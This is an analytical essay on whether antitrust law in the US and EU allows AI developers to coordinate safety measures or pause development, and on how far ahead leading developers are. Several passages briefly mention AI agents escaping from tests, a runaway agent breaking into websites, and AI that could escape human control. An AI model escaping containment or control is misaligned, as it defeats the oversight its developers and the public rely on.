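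A legal mandate largely removes the problem, because companies that obey the same statute are not conspiring with one another. Approval from officials alone does not protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known about their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that officials could not grant an immunity Congress had not authorised. Developers who agreed on a slowdown at one of their White House meetings would still be exposed to antitrust liability.

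The industry's planned standards body has a similar weakness. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed stock exchanges to fix their members' commissions because Congress had given the Securities and Exchange Commission power to supervise those rates. A standards body without government oversight could not use that defence.

### How a credible pause proves the agreement

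Felstead's most important point is that the terms that make a pause work also prove that an agreement exists and what it says. Developers that want to trust each other have to write these terms down, whereas companies in an ordinary cartel hide their agreement, so proving it can take years.

| Term of the pause | Why developers want it | What it gives a plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| A written trigger and condition for resuming | Nobody can claim that its own model does not count | The terms of the limit on output |
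| A duty to notify the others | Rivals stop before they can take advantage | Proof that competitors communicated about what they would develop |
| Inspection of training runs | Each developer can see that the rest have stopped | A record that all of them complied |
| A penalty for continuing | Going fast no longer pays | Proof that the companies did not act independently |

A price-fixing cartel also has to agree on terms, catch members who cheat and punish them. The first two-developer game would describe price-fixing just as well if being cautious meant charging a high price and going fast meant undercutting a rival. The important difference is that buyers lose from price-fixing while the public may gain from a pause, but a court that applies the per se rule doesn't consider that difference.

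As a result, developers are most likely to break the promises that are legally safest to make. A voluntary pause carries little legal risk, but in the first game each developer does better by ignoring it.

Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses from a Section 1 violation, and each participant can be liable for the whole amount. Suppose an unlawful slowdown made a service worth $1 a month less to each of 20 million subscribers for a year. They would lose $240 million, and the companies would owe $720 million. A company with revenue of $60 billion could afford that, but claims from business customers might be far larger.

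A court could also order the companies to end the pause, which might worry its supporters more than damages would. Violating the Sherman Act can bring up to ten years in prison, although prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for flagrant cartels such as secret price-fixing. Felstead thinks the prospect of years of litigation, including suits by state attorneys general who don't have to follow federal policy, would discourage developers even from agreements that might survive in court.

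### The five forms of sharing, by legal risk

No court has ruled on any of the five forms of sharing between AI developers. This table gives my own ranking, based on the cases above and on the distinctions that Mondaq and Felstead draw.

| Form of sharing | Risk under Section 1 | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information on hazards and incidents | Low | Including prices, training plans or release dates |
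| Common written standards | Low to moderate | Tests designed to exclude a rival, or a ban on doing better than the standard |
| A common overseer | Moderate | Control by a few competitors, with power to block releases |
| Common capability thresholds | High | A fixed limit that no safeguard can lift |
| An agreed pause | Highest | Binding terms and penalties |

The order matches the earlier ranking by how much control a company gives up. This makes sense because Section 1 protects each company's freedom to make its own competitive decisions.

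Companies often write common product standards, and courts usually judge them under the rule of reason. But some companies may use a standard against a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire safety association's annual meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product. The steel makers said they were worried about fire, but the Supreme Court upheld the plastic producer's victory. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would run a similar antitrust risk if their standards body's tests shut out Meta.

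Capability thresholds are harder to classify. If any developer can pass the threshold as soon as its own safeguards are good enough, the arrangement looks somewhat like a product safety standard. The second principle in OpenAI's statement of 30 November works this way. The first principle, a limit on how far AI may surpass people, would hold back even a developer with excellent safeguards, and is much closer to a pause.

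The legal risk also depends on what information developers exchange and how. According to Mondaq, discussing model capabilities, training investment and release timing is closer to being unlawful than reporting vulnerabilities. Reporting perplexity scores in confidence to a common overseer, instead of publishing them, would therefore reduce both the legal risk and the danger of speeding up the race.

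### Whether developers need a waiver

Anthropic has been asking for legal clarity for some time. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes an earlier request from the company that regulators issue guidance on which kinds of safety coordination they permit.

In September 2026, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the narrow antitrust waiver Amodei requested would let the talks go ahead without officials present. Miller (2026) describes this as a request for permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, which goes well beyond exchanging safety findings.

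Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin building confidence in its safety work.

Officials from both parties have mostly agreed with Altman that the existing law is sufficient. Mondaq collects several of their statements:

- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that current law could accommodate coordination on safety. Any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", he said.
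- Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, argued that existing laws already deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and make no exception for AI.
- Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under Biden, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. He also said AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products.

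FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson fears that an exemption would protect the leading companies. Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would grant them one, Huamani reports.

These answers are convincing about safety talks, but they don't establish that a slowdown would be lawful. Kanter's second remark suggests that he sees no need for one. Mondaq notes that a proposal to coordinate the speed of development would force officials to distinguish sharing safety information from limiting output. Woodward and Amodei could both be right if Woodward means warnings about vulnerabilities and Amodei means joint limits on training.

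For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a group of antitrust experts in November and published their answers without names or a count. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety against harm to competition at all, so guidance that promised to do so might not hold up.

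Felstead takes a position between Amodei and his critics. He opposes a general exemption but wants a narrow mechanism for safety agreements, with conditions that stop companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion. He thinks a statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would be the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

Developers can at least lobby together for a law that permits or requires a slowdown. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has held that antitrust law does not bar competitors from jointly seeking legislation, even if it would help them and hurt their rivals.

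### Routes that already exist

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Existing law protects them in several ways, but most of these protections cover research and warnings, which are already the least risky activities.

In a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies were unlikely to violate antitrust law by properly exchanging technical information about cyber threats, such as an attack's signature or a way to block it. A developer that learned how agents had escaped from a test could reasonably rely on the same reasoning to warn its competitors. The statement does not cover the timing of companies' training or product releases. According to Mondaq, Woodward alluded to the statement when he discussed AI safety.

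To request a business review letter, a company describes a plan to the Justice Department and asks whether the department currently intends to challenge it. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the department relaunched the programme on 8 July. On 5 August it withdrew a 1987 letter to Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote.

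The department left the letter in place for 39 years, but the withdrawal shows that it can change its mind, and its antitrust leadership has changed often. Gail Slater, Omeed Assefi and Stanley Woodward each led the antitrust division during 2026, and President Trump nominated a fourth person, Adam Candeub, in July, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). A letter also does not stop customers or states from suing, although a judge may find it persuasive.

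Congress passed the first version of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984 to encourage joint research. Under the act, courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If its members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, not triple that amount.

Developers could use the act to build better monitoring tools together. But its definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, as a pause would. The act also protects bodies that write standards if they follow open and balanced procedures and allow appeals. That protection doesn't extend to the companies taking part, so Google and OpenAI could still face triple damages for agreements they made there.

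The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaborations among competitors in December 2024. Felstead reports that the agencies have since opened a joint inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and that several submissions ask for protection for AI safety work. He wants the new guidelines to explain when a court should weigh a pause under the rule of reason. That explanation would help most with federal enforcers, because the agencies' guidelines cannot bind judges or private plaintiffs.

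Section 708 of the Defense Production Act comes closest to the waiver Amodei wants. It lets the president arrange voluntary agreements among competitors when there may be a direct threat to national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. The attorney general has to find that an agreement less harmful to competition would not achieve the same purpose, and officials have to supervise the meetings.

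This route would involve the government much more closely than Amodei thought necessary. It also depends on a president who has rejected calls to slow AI development. Under a different president, it might be quicker than waiting for Congress.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

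The plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly responded to Amodei in agreement. Huamani reports that they say it began with the employees' petition in July. They object to what they call the "shortcut" of replacing each company's own responsibility with collective restraint. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

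Plaintiffs' first difficulty will be proving that there was an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), they must allege facts that plausibly suggest one, and parallel behavior by rivals is not enough. Altman specifically promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, which a company can do on its own, and Musk said research was unlikely to slow. But an agreement does not have to be secret or written, and a public offer that rivals accept within hours could be evidence of one.

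The AI subscribers who are suing will also have to show that they lost something. Legal 500 describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. The subscribers can point to actual delays, such as the shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI reportedly shelved it after running its own tests, and the subscribers accept that a company may hold back a model for its own reasons.

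SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and send the claims against it to arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the company (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). I found no ruling on the merits by early December. A dismissal would not necessarily mean that a pause is lawful, because the court might find only that the companies had never agreed to one.

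The same four companies also face a lawsuit for failing to stop. Atkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* that nonprofits sued them and Meta in a California state court on 12 November, seeking to freeze the development of advanced AI that could escape human control. If the nonprofits won, the companies would be stopping under a court order, which is much easier to defend than stopping by agreement.

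### How carmakers cooperated on smog

Judges have some reason to distrust competitors who cooperate for the public good. In the early 1950s, researchers linked the smog in Los Angeles to car exhaust. The leading American carmakers set up a joint research programme through their trade association, and in 1955 they agreed to share patents on pollution controls without charging each other royalties.

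In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*. The department alleged that they had used the programme to avoid competing on pollution controls, by agreeing that no company would announce or install a new device before the others and by delaying devices that were ready.

The government also alleged that in 1964 the companies agreed to tell California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That June, the state approved four devices made by other companies, which meant carmakers would have to fit controls to their 1966 models. The carmakers soon announced that they could meet the earlier date with their own devices.

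The companies settled in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court tested the allegations at trial. The settlement barred them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls and restricted the technical information they could exchange.

A carmaker that installed an effective device first would have raised its own costs and shown regulators that other carmakers could install one too. Because the companies shared their patents, it also could not have profited much from the invention. The alleged agreement therefore gave each company less reason to invent anything and assured it that no rival would make it look bad by moving first.

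AI developers would be agreeing to delay dangerous capabilities, while the carmakers allegedly delayed a safeguard. But a common safety standard could also delay safeguards if developers treated it as a maximum. If one company invented a better monitor that made its models slower to run, its competitors might prefer that nobody use it until the next revision of the standard, and could defend the delay as a way to keep safety practices consistent.

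To prevent that, the agreement should set a minimum and let any developer exceed it without asking the others. Developers should also be free to disagree in front of regulators about what is technically possible. California learned from suppliers outside the carmakers' agreement that the carmakers could move faster, which is a good reason to keep independent safety companies and smaller developers outside any single body's control.

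### How EU law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A joint limit on training could fit nearly every item on that list.

The article also contains an explicit exception. Companies can defend an agreement if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in the market. Companies can in principle use this defence even for the most serious restrictions, whereas American courts will not consider any justification for an agreement that is illegal per se.

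The European Commission applied the exception to an agreement that resembles a capability threshold. Companies making more than 90% of the washing machines sold in Europe had agreed to stop producing and importing the least efficient ones. The Commission accepted this limit on output in a decision published in 2000. It estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of buying better machines.

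Developers would find it harder to quantify the benefit of a pause, because nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe the way they can measure electricity use. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors, benefits to society also count only if the people who benefit substantially overlap with the consumers in the affected market. This might be less of a problem for developers, since a disaster large enough to justify a pause would presumably hurt their customers too.

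In a similar case against carmakers, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million in 2021 for colluding with Daimler on systems that clean diesel exhaust. Daimler was not fined because it reported the arrangement. The companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but they agreed not to compete by using it fully. They agreed, for example, on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid. This was the first time the Commission treated collusion on technical development alone as a cartel.

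A waiver from Congress would not protect developers from EU fines, because a pause that affects European customers would also have to satisfy Article 101. Those fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, or $6 billion for a developer with revenue of $60 billion.

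## Whether developers outside the agreement would undo it

An agreement to slow down binds only the developers that join it. Critics argue that it can gain no more time than its members' lead over other developers, and that it shortens that lead while it is in force. If the members are *L* months ahead and the agreement reduces their lead by *d* months a year, outsiders catch up after *L*/*d* years. For example, a nine-month lead that shrinks by three months a year lasts three years.

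Developers outside the agreement may slow down too, because some of them copy the leaders and would have less to copy, and because governments can restrict the chips they train on. Until outsiders caught up, members would still have the most capable models, which could do the most damage. An agreement could therefore reduce the danger for years even if outsiders eventually undid it.

Amodei accepted much of the objection in February 2025. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that the argument about China jumping ahead if America slowed down was "absolutely correct". He suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead on safety. The two years were only an example, and his more recent estimate of the lead is much shorter.

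### How far ahead the leading developers are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has published separate estimates for open-weight models and Chinese models. The UK's AI Security Institute gave a range for open models in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Tom's Hardware reported Mozilla's estimate. Amodei compared American and Chinese models in early 2025 and again in November 2026.

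| Estimate | Lead | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, early 2025 | 7 to 10 months | Leading American models with one model from DeepSeek |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | About 3 months on average | The best models of any kind with the best open-weight models |
| AI Security Institute, December 2025 | 4 to 8 months | Closed models with open ones |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | About 7 months on average since 2023 | The best American models with the best Chinese ones |
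| Mozilla, September 2026 | Just over 4 months | Closed American models with open-weight ones |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | American frontier developers with Chinese ones |

Epoch's two figures are compatible because some of the best open-weight models have come from American companies, including Meta. Mozilla's four months is harder to reconcile with Amodei's range, since many leading open-weight models are Chinese. The two estimates may differ partly because Mozilla can compare only models that the public can use, while Amodei also knows what Anthropic has not released.

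In November, unnamed people said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more capable than anything they sold, according to a story that the site Freedom Bunker (2026) reposted from another outlet. If they are right, the two companies' lead is larger than it looks from their released models.

A single benchmark can also make two models look closer than they are. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) said in July that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was quickly catching up. Freedom Bunker reports that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November and was 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index. Astra was two months old by then, but Moonshot may be more than two months behind on other measures.

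The gap in computing power is much wider. Aqib Zakaria estimated in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* that in October 2026 the United States had the equivalent of more than 30 million Nvidia H100 chips, while China had about one million and could rent almost another million in Southeast Asia, a ratio of about 15 to 1. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer with a fifteenth of the chips would need more than two and a half years to make up the difference through better methods.

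Chinese developers are closer than that partly because they don't need to match the whole American stock of chips, much of which serves customers. They can also learn from published research and from the answers American models give. But the chip shortage could hurt them more as AI systems do more of the research, because those systems run on chips.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long. Amodei's range answers "by how much" and is the most relevant to an American slowdown. He has reasons to favor either a high or a low estimate, since a long lead would make a slowdown seem feasible and a short one would make the export controls he wants seem urgent.

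### What a waiting period would cost

If a developer finished two much more capable models a year and lost the full 60 to 90 days of Amodei's proposed wait each time, it would fall behind by about four to six months every year.

This is an upper bound because research continues with the older model. In the earlier example, the time lost was a third of the wait, so developers would lose 40 to 60 days a year with two waits. The table shows how long outsiders would take to catch up.

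| Rule and yearly cost | If the lead is 6 months | If the lead is 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day wait, all of it lost (6 months) | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60-day wait, all of it lost (4 months) | 1.5 years | 3 years |
| 90-day wait, a third lost (2 months) | 3 years | 6 years |
| 60-day wait, a third lost (1.3 months) | 4.5 years | 9 years |

The longer times are not forecasts, since AI research is unlikely to stay this regular for nine years. With the larger jump in ability from the same example, two 60-day waits would set developers back 96 days a year, and a six-month lead would last a little under two years. The delay would also grow if developers built new models more often. At four generations a year, 90-day waits would run almost back to back, and developers would nearly always be doing capability research with the previous model.

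Gould and Bostock used a forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would cause a total delay of 126 days. That is about two-thirds of a six-month lead, or a third of a 12-month one, so the United States could follow the rule and stay ahead on either figure, though not comfortably on the first. Anthropic's six-week training delay would use at most between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. Amodei wrote in a footnote that smaller-scale work continues in the meantime and will recover part of the lost time, but far from all of it.

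### American developers that stay out

Other American companies could undo a partial agreement sooner than Chinese ones could. Amodei thinks the American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a 60-day wait delayed a participating developer by the full 60 days twice a year, it would lose a three-month lead in nine months.

Anthropic has seen a rival benefit from its restraint. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, partly because it was not sure it wanted to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race started anyway. Amodei thought the delay had "real commercial consequences".

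Few American developers today are outside every agreement. Google and Meta signed the White House Accord but not the Paris call, and Google is helping to plan a standards body whose first evaluations will probably not include Meta. A company can therefore accept auditors and remain free to build its next model while others wait. American legislators can fix this without help from abroad, since all these companies are subject to the same federal law.

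Google kept releasing models while two rivals held work back. It released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks, ending with Neon on 18 November, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. In the same period, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic put off pretraining its next model. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that Neon ranks third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and first on the firm's index of coding agents.

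Google broke no promise, because it had not agreed to hold anything back, and the releases are not evidence of its motives. It also took some precautions. The Free Press Journal reports that Google will give a cybersecurity version of Neon only to trusted defenders. Despite its restraint, Anthropic released two models of its own on 9 November, so it was still competing with Google.

Restraint by OpenAI and Anthropic did not stop Google's releases, but this case is weak evidence that Google gained from their restraint. Neon did not take first place overall, and Artificial Analysis considered it a small improvement over Google's previous model. Google had also presumably done much of the work on Neon before its rivals slowed down. A better test will come in 2027, when Anthropic's delayed model is ready and Google's next large model may be too.

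### What Chinese officials and companies have said

Chinese officials say they want to cooperate on AI safety, but they reject the terms Amodei offered. In his September essay, he asked the United States to coordinate with China while keeping advanced chips from it, and said democracies should maintain a lead "as large as possible", as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* noted.

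Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Xi Jinping was milder at the White House that month when he said China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", as quoted in AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

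Some Chinese developers have made written safety promises. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 alongside OpenAI and Google. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed a Chinese industry alliance's commitments on testing for dangerous behaviour and disclosing safety practices. ByteDance has since set up an Alignment & Preparedness team, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware.

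These promises make it plausible that Chinese companies would adopt common safety practices, but none of them involves slowing down. A Chinese company has little reason to accept a limit proposed by people who also want it to stay behind. It might accept a limit that let it catch up, as a common capability threshold would, but many American politicians would oppose such a threshold for that reason.

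### Open-weight publishers

A developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights can undo a threshold for everyone at once, because no later agreement can withdraw them. Freedom Bunker reports that Chinese companies published new flagship models nearly every month in 2026. Mozilla estimates that an agreement among American developers of closed models would keep a new capability out of general circulation for about four months.

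Four months can still help if defenders use the time. The Straits Times reported that its training delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. A software company with early access to a strong model could do the same before criminals had a comparable one. Four months would help much less against biological weapons, because nobody can reliably develop a vaccine and distribute it to billions of people in that time.

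### Chip controls and stolen models

Governments can try to keep the lead from shrinking by slowing the outsiders. Export controls would have to slow Chinese progress by about 11% to 17% to offset a loss of 40 to 60 days a year, and by a third to a half to offset the full four to six months.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI, and the most capable chips are American designs. But American export policy has loosened. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) reports that the US government has considered sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case since January 2026. The government limits these sales to half of domestic sales and takes 25% of the price. China has been reluctant to buy, partly because it wants its own chip industry.

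Amodei's November essay supports three bills, Mowshowitz notes. They address different weaknesses in the controls:

- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block a chip export and ban the sale of chips more powerful than the H200.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location, which would make smuggling harder.
- The MATCH Act would restrict exports and servicing of immersion lithography machines, which print fine circuits onto chips.

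China imported about 90 of these machines a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate it could approach parity in making AI chips within a decade, according to ChinaTalk. The MATCH Act might therefore preserve an American advantage into the 2030s, but it would do little to protect a lead of six to 12 months next year. Controls on chips would work sooner, though Chinese companies can still rent chips abroad. China could also retaliate by restricting rare earths. American data centres depend on Chinese components, as Kyle Chan of Brookings points out in NDTV.

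Chip controls also don't prevent theft. Someone who steals a model's weights gets all its abilities at once and needs only enough chips to run it. Anthropic's stated reason for delaying training is therefore sensible, since a developer whose weights are stolen no longer has a lead it can use for safety work.

Distillation is slower and harder to stop. A company asks a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic says Chinese rivals are closing the gap this way, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). KPBS reported that American security agencies made similar accusations in September, but that China's Commerce Ministry called them groundless and said many AI companies use the technique.

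If Anthropic is right, the objection to slowing down is weaker than it looks. Suppose a third of Chinese progress comes from copying American models. A slowdown that delayed American developers by three months would then delay Chinese developers by about one month, so the American lead would shrink by two months instead of three. Delaying releases would limit copying the most, because outsiders need access to a model to copy it. A waiting period that applied only to internal research would leave the model on sale for them to copy.

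### The US–China dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what Trump calls "super intelligence", and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that China calls the technology AI. Neither statement mentions limits on development, and Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

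On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said a leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November would advance the dialogue, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 17 November the talks were still due, and officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

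In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country was a likely trigger. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with an attack that Hugging Face had already disclosed until 20 July, so warnings could be slow to arrive even through a well-staffed channel.

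The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, which is valuable even if the two countries never agree on anything else, but it does not slow either of them down. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

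### Britain's proposed G20 compact

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for leaders to agree at the G20 summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, its four parts would be human control over AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of developers, and public benefit. The AI Security Institute plans to publish technical standards for discussion at the G20's meeting in Miami.

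The G20 includes the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris call. It decides by consensus and cannot punish a member that ignores an agreement. The Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) notes that Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The compact is still only a British proposal and does not aim to stop development, according to Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

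The timetable is also slow. At two model generations a year, developers would finish about two more before the summit. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, in The Straits Times, reports that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait that long. The compact could do more good as a common description of what developers should report and let others test. Countries could write that description into their own laws before 2027.

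### Which forms of sharing need nearly everyone

Any two developers can benefit from exchanging warnings. If OpenAI explains how its agents escaped from a test, Anthropic can fix the same weakness whether or not Moonshot joins. Common standards for containing tests also work among a few companies, because each company avoids its own accidents and a precaution that takes days gives outsiders very little advantage. A common overseer can also be useful to a small group, and would have tested its methods by the time China or anyone else wanted to join.

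The risk that outside developers would undo a capability threshold depends largely on how long it makes participating developers wait. American developers could spend a few weeks meeting its conditions without losing their lead over China, as long as other American companies had to wait too. OpenAI wants its first threshold to depend on better monitoring, which might take years to develop. If it did, developers would need Chinese companies to accept the same limit within about a year, and open-weight publishers sooner.

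An agreed six-month pause would use up half or all of Amodei's estimated lead, so a longer one would need nearly every capable developer to take part, unless developers expected to lose control of the next model. They would then have good reason to stop even if China continued, because building such a model first would be no advantage. Trump and Xi have not said they believe any model is that dangerous, and until they do, both will probably treat a long pause as a concession to the other.
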